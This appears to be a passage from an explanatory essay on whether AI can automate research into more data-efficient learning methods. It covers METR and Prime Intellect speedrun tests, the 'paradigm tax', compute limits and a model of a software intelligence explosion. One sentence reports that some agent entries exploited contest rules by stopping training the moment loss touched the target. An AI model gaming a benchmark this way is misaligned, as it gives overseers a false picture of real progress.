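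METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on the March 2026 record. It retested every claimed improvement, because training times vary by chance. The retests showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, the equivalent of one or two human contributions. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. METR estimates that humans spending $10,000 would have achieved an improvement of about 4%.

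The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The agents also wasted money, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't improve their best results much.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which the model found by timing the steps of its own runs. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. Some only exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the loss touched the target.

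Newer models do much better. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models on another track of the contest, where entrants may change only how the network updates its weights and a few related settings. Entries are scored by how many training steps they need to reach the target loss. Each step uses a batch of text, so if the batch size stays the same, fewer steps also mean less data.

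| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,290 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

The models had no access to the internet. After a day, Fable 5 had cut the number of training steps to 3,010, and it kept improving for more than a week. By the end, it had cut the steps by 17%, compared with 21% for the human record. AI may have contributed to the human record, because Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 held the record in May, at 2,930 steps, after agents had made about 10,000 runs.

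Prime Intellect found that almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. Fable 5 and Opus 5 retested borderline results, retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run or mistook their own bugs for proof that it was bad. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and every successful ingredient resembled something already published. Prime Intellect doesn't know whether this is a real limit on what AI can do or a result of the narrow task.

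### Has AI invented a learning method that leading companies use?

No leading AI company is publicly known to have adopted a learning method that AI invented. People invented Muon, a rule for turning error signals into weight changes, for the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers have since adopted it widely. AI has improved parts of the training process, though. METR (2026) cites AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, which sped up the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips, and autoresearch, which made Karpathy's nanochat train faster. These improvements save computation but don't make a model learn more from each example.

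Companies keep their best methods secret, so an AI-invented method could already be in use. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which makes this less likely at Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

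The speedrun tests are also a few months old and used models released before GPT-6. The mathematical results that changed Patel's mind about automated research refute the strongest version of the claim that inefficient learners can't have original ideas, because a model that needed trillions of words to learn mathematics has since proved things that no person could.

Mathematics is an unusually good fit for AI, however. Somebody has already stated the problem, a program can check the proof, and a correct proof stays correct. Some problems in research on learning are similar. For example, "reach this loss with 100 million tokens" is a clear goal, and AI may soon be very good at it. But every attempt requires a training run, and a method that works best in a small experiment may fail in a larger one, as training on cellular automata did. Choosing a test that would show whether a system can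 learn a job is also harder, and AI's results in mathematics provide little evidence that it can do this well.

### A new paradigm without textbooks

Forethought expects AI to have particular trouble with methods it invents itself. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of human-written tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. People will have written nothing about a method that an AI has just discovered. Adding the AI's own paper to the next model's training data would help only a little, because models learn poorly from a handful of documents. An AI that equals human researchers at improving transformers could therefore fall behind them again when it switches to a new method.

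Forethought calls this the *paradigm tax*. To train its models on a new method, a company can have AI generate many varied examples of the method in use, but this takes time and computation, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text. The company can avoid the tax by staying with methods its models have already learned, but that leaves promising ideas unexplored. This is a problem for anyone hoping that AI will find a sample-efficient learner. Such a learner could master a new method from one paper, so finding it would end the tax, but the AI doing the search would not yet have that ability.

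The other obstacle is a limit on data quality. Companies have improved their training data mainly by collecting what people already know, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the experts, it can no longer learn from them and has to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting itself harder problems with checkable answers. The author thinks this will work but be harder. The limit probably has a small effect if progress has not slowed in fields where the data are already close to expert level.

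The author expects these problems to delay an acceleration but not stop it, because they make every stage harder by roughly the same proportion. In the table's invented example, three successive advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months without data problems.

| | First advance | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data problems | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| Every advance takes 50% longer | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
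| The delay factor doubles each time (1.5, 3, 6) | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 54 months |

With a constant delay, each advance still takes half as long as the one before. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. The last row shows how much depends on the delay staying constant. The delay might grow if each new method were less like anything people had written about. It might also shrink, because better learning methods would need fewer examples. The author expects the paradigm tax to disappear eventually for this reason.

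A good learning method found inside a data centre would probably work elsewhere too, even though a trained network often fails outside its training. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method trained a network to master each game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. AI companies could test a new learning method on many kinds of digital work before trying it in an office.

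AI would still need examples of each job. The author calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Many firms might refuse to share such records because their ways of working give them an advantage over competitors. The author expects firms to share them under exclusive agreements, in which a firm's data trains only the AI that works for that firm. He or she guesses that AI would then learn most work in competitive industries within a year. That seems optimistic for jobs where decisions take more than a year to show results.

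### Computation for experiments

The strongest objection to fast automated research is that ideas about learning need testing, and tests need chips. Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / [w + (1 − w)/k]

If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

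AI could partly get around this by choosing better experiments or running ones that need less compute. Several models in Prime Intellect's tests built small simulations to try out ideas before doing a full training run, but the simulations were sometimes wrong. The Chinese model Kimi K3 tuned part of its weight-updating rule until the result looked almost perfect in simulation, but the real training run came out slightly worse than before.

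Small experiments can also miss ideas that, like the transformer, are useful mainly at large scale. Thousands of automated researchers with small budgets might test the next such idea and discard it. A Forethought article suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and acknowledges that this could very plausibly prevent a self-sustaining acceleration.

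The objection may be weaker for sample efficiency than for other research, because experiments with little data can require fairly little computation. The training behind the 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency took about 10²¹ operations, assuming about six operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly 1/300 of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so a large company could run many such experiments. The speedrun contributors METR interviewed spent only $3,000–4,000 each on computation for all their records, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck. A method that worked only in brain-sized networks would take much more computation to find.

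### Two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

Computing power also limits how many AI systems can do research at once. Tadepalli models this limit to find out when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which economists call a software intelligence explosion. In the model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

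AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly, but the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of task, but without efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover all of them.

Tadepalli calculates a *return* for each condition. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Above 1, each round of research yields more than enough extra AI labour to pay for the next, harder round. In natural logarithms per year,

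efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The capability return uses METR's time horizons:

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.93 is the yearly growth of time horizons, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software. The 1.31 describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 0.39 measures how poorly one research task substitutes for another.

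Both returns are above 1, but the efficiency return is only barely above it, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so that result is more reliable.

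In the model, AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. OpenAI's agents still fail at many short tasks, so the capability return may be too high. The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments and for training new models. If fixed training computation halved the efficiency return, as Forethought's suggestion would imply, the return would fall to about 0.5 and the acceleration would fade.

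### How much sooner AI could find a better learner

Finding one or two new methods doesn't require an acceleration that continues forever. A temporary speed-up might be enough. Suppose the missing method would take nine years at the old pace of research, which was the median wait in Scott Alexander's calculation for an advance as big as the transformer. If research now goes twice as fast and its speed doubles every year, then after t years it has covered

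2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

years of progress at the old pace. This reaches nine after about two years.

| Speed of the relevant research, compared with the old pace | Time to cover nine years of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6.9 years |
| 2 times | 4.5 years |
| 3 times | 3 years |
| 2 times at first, doubling every year | 2 years |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 describes progress on well-specified tasks, so using it here assumes that conceptual research has sped up just as much. If AI has mostly accelerated routine work, the top row may be more accurate. The last row assumes that neither chip nor data problems slow the growth.

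AI companies might also slow down on purpose. On September 12, during METR's investigation, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.
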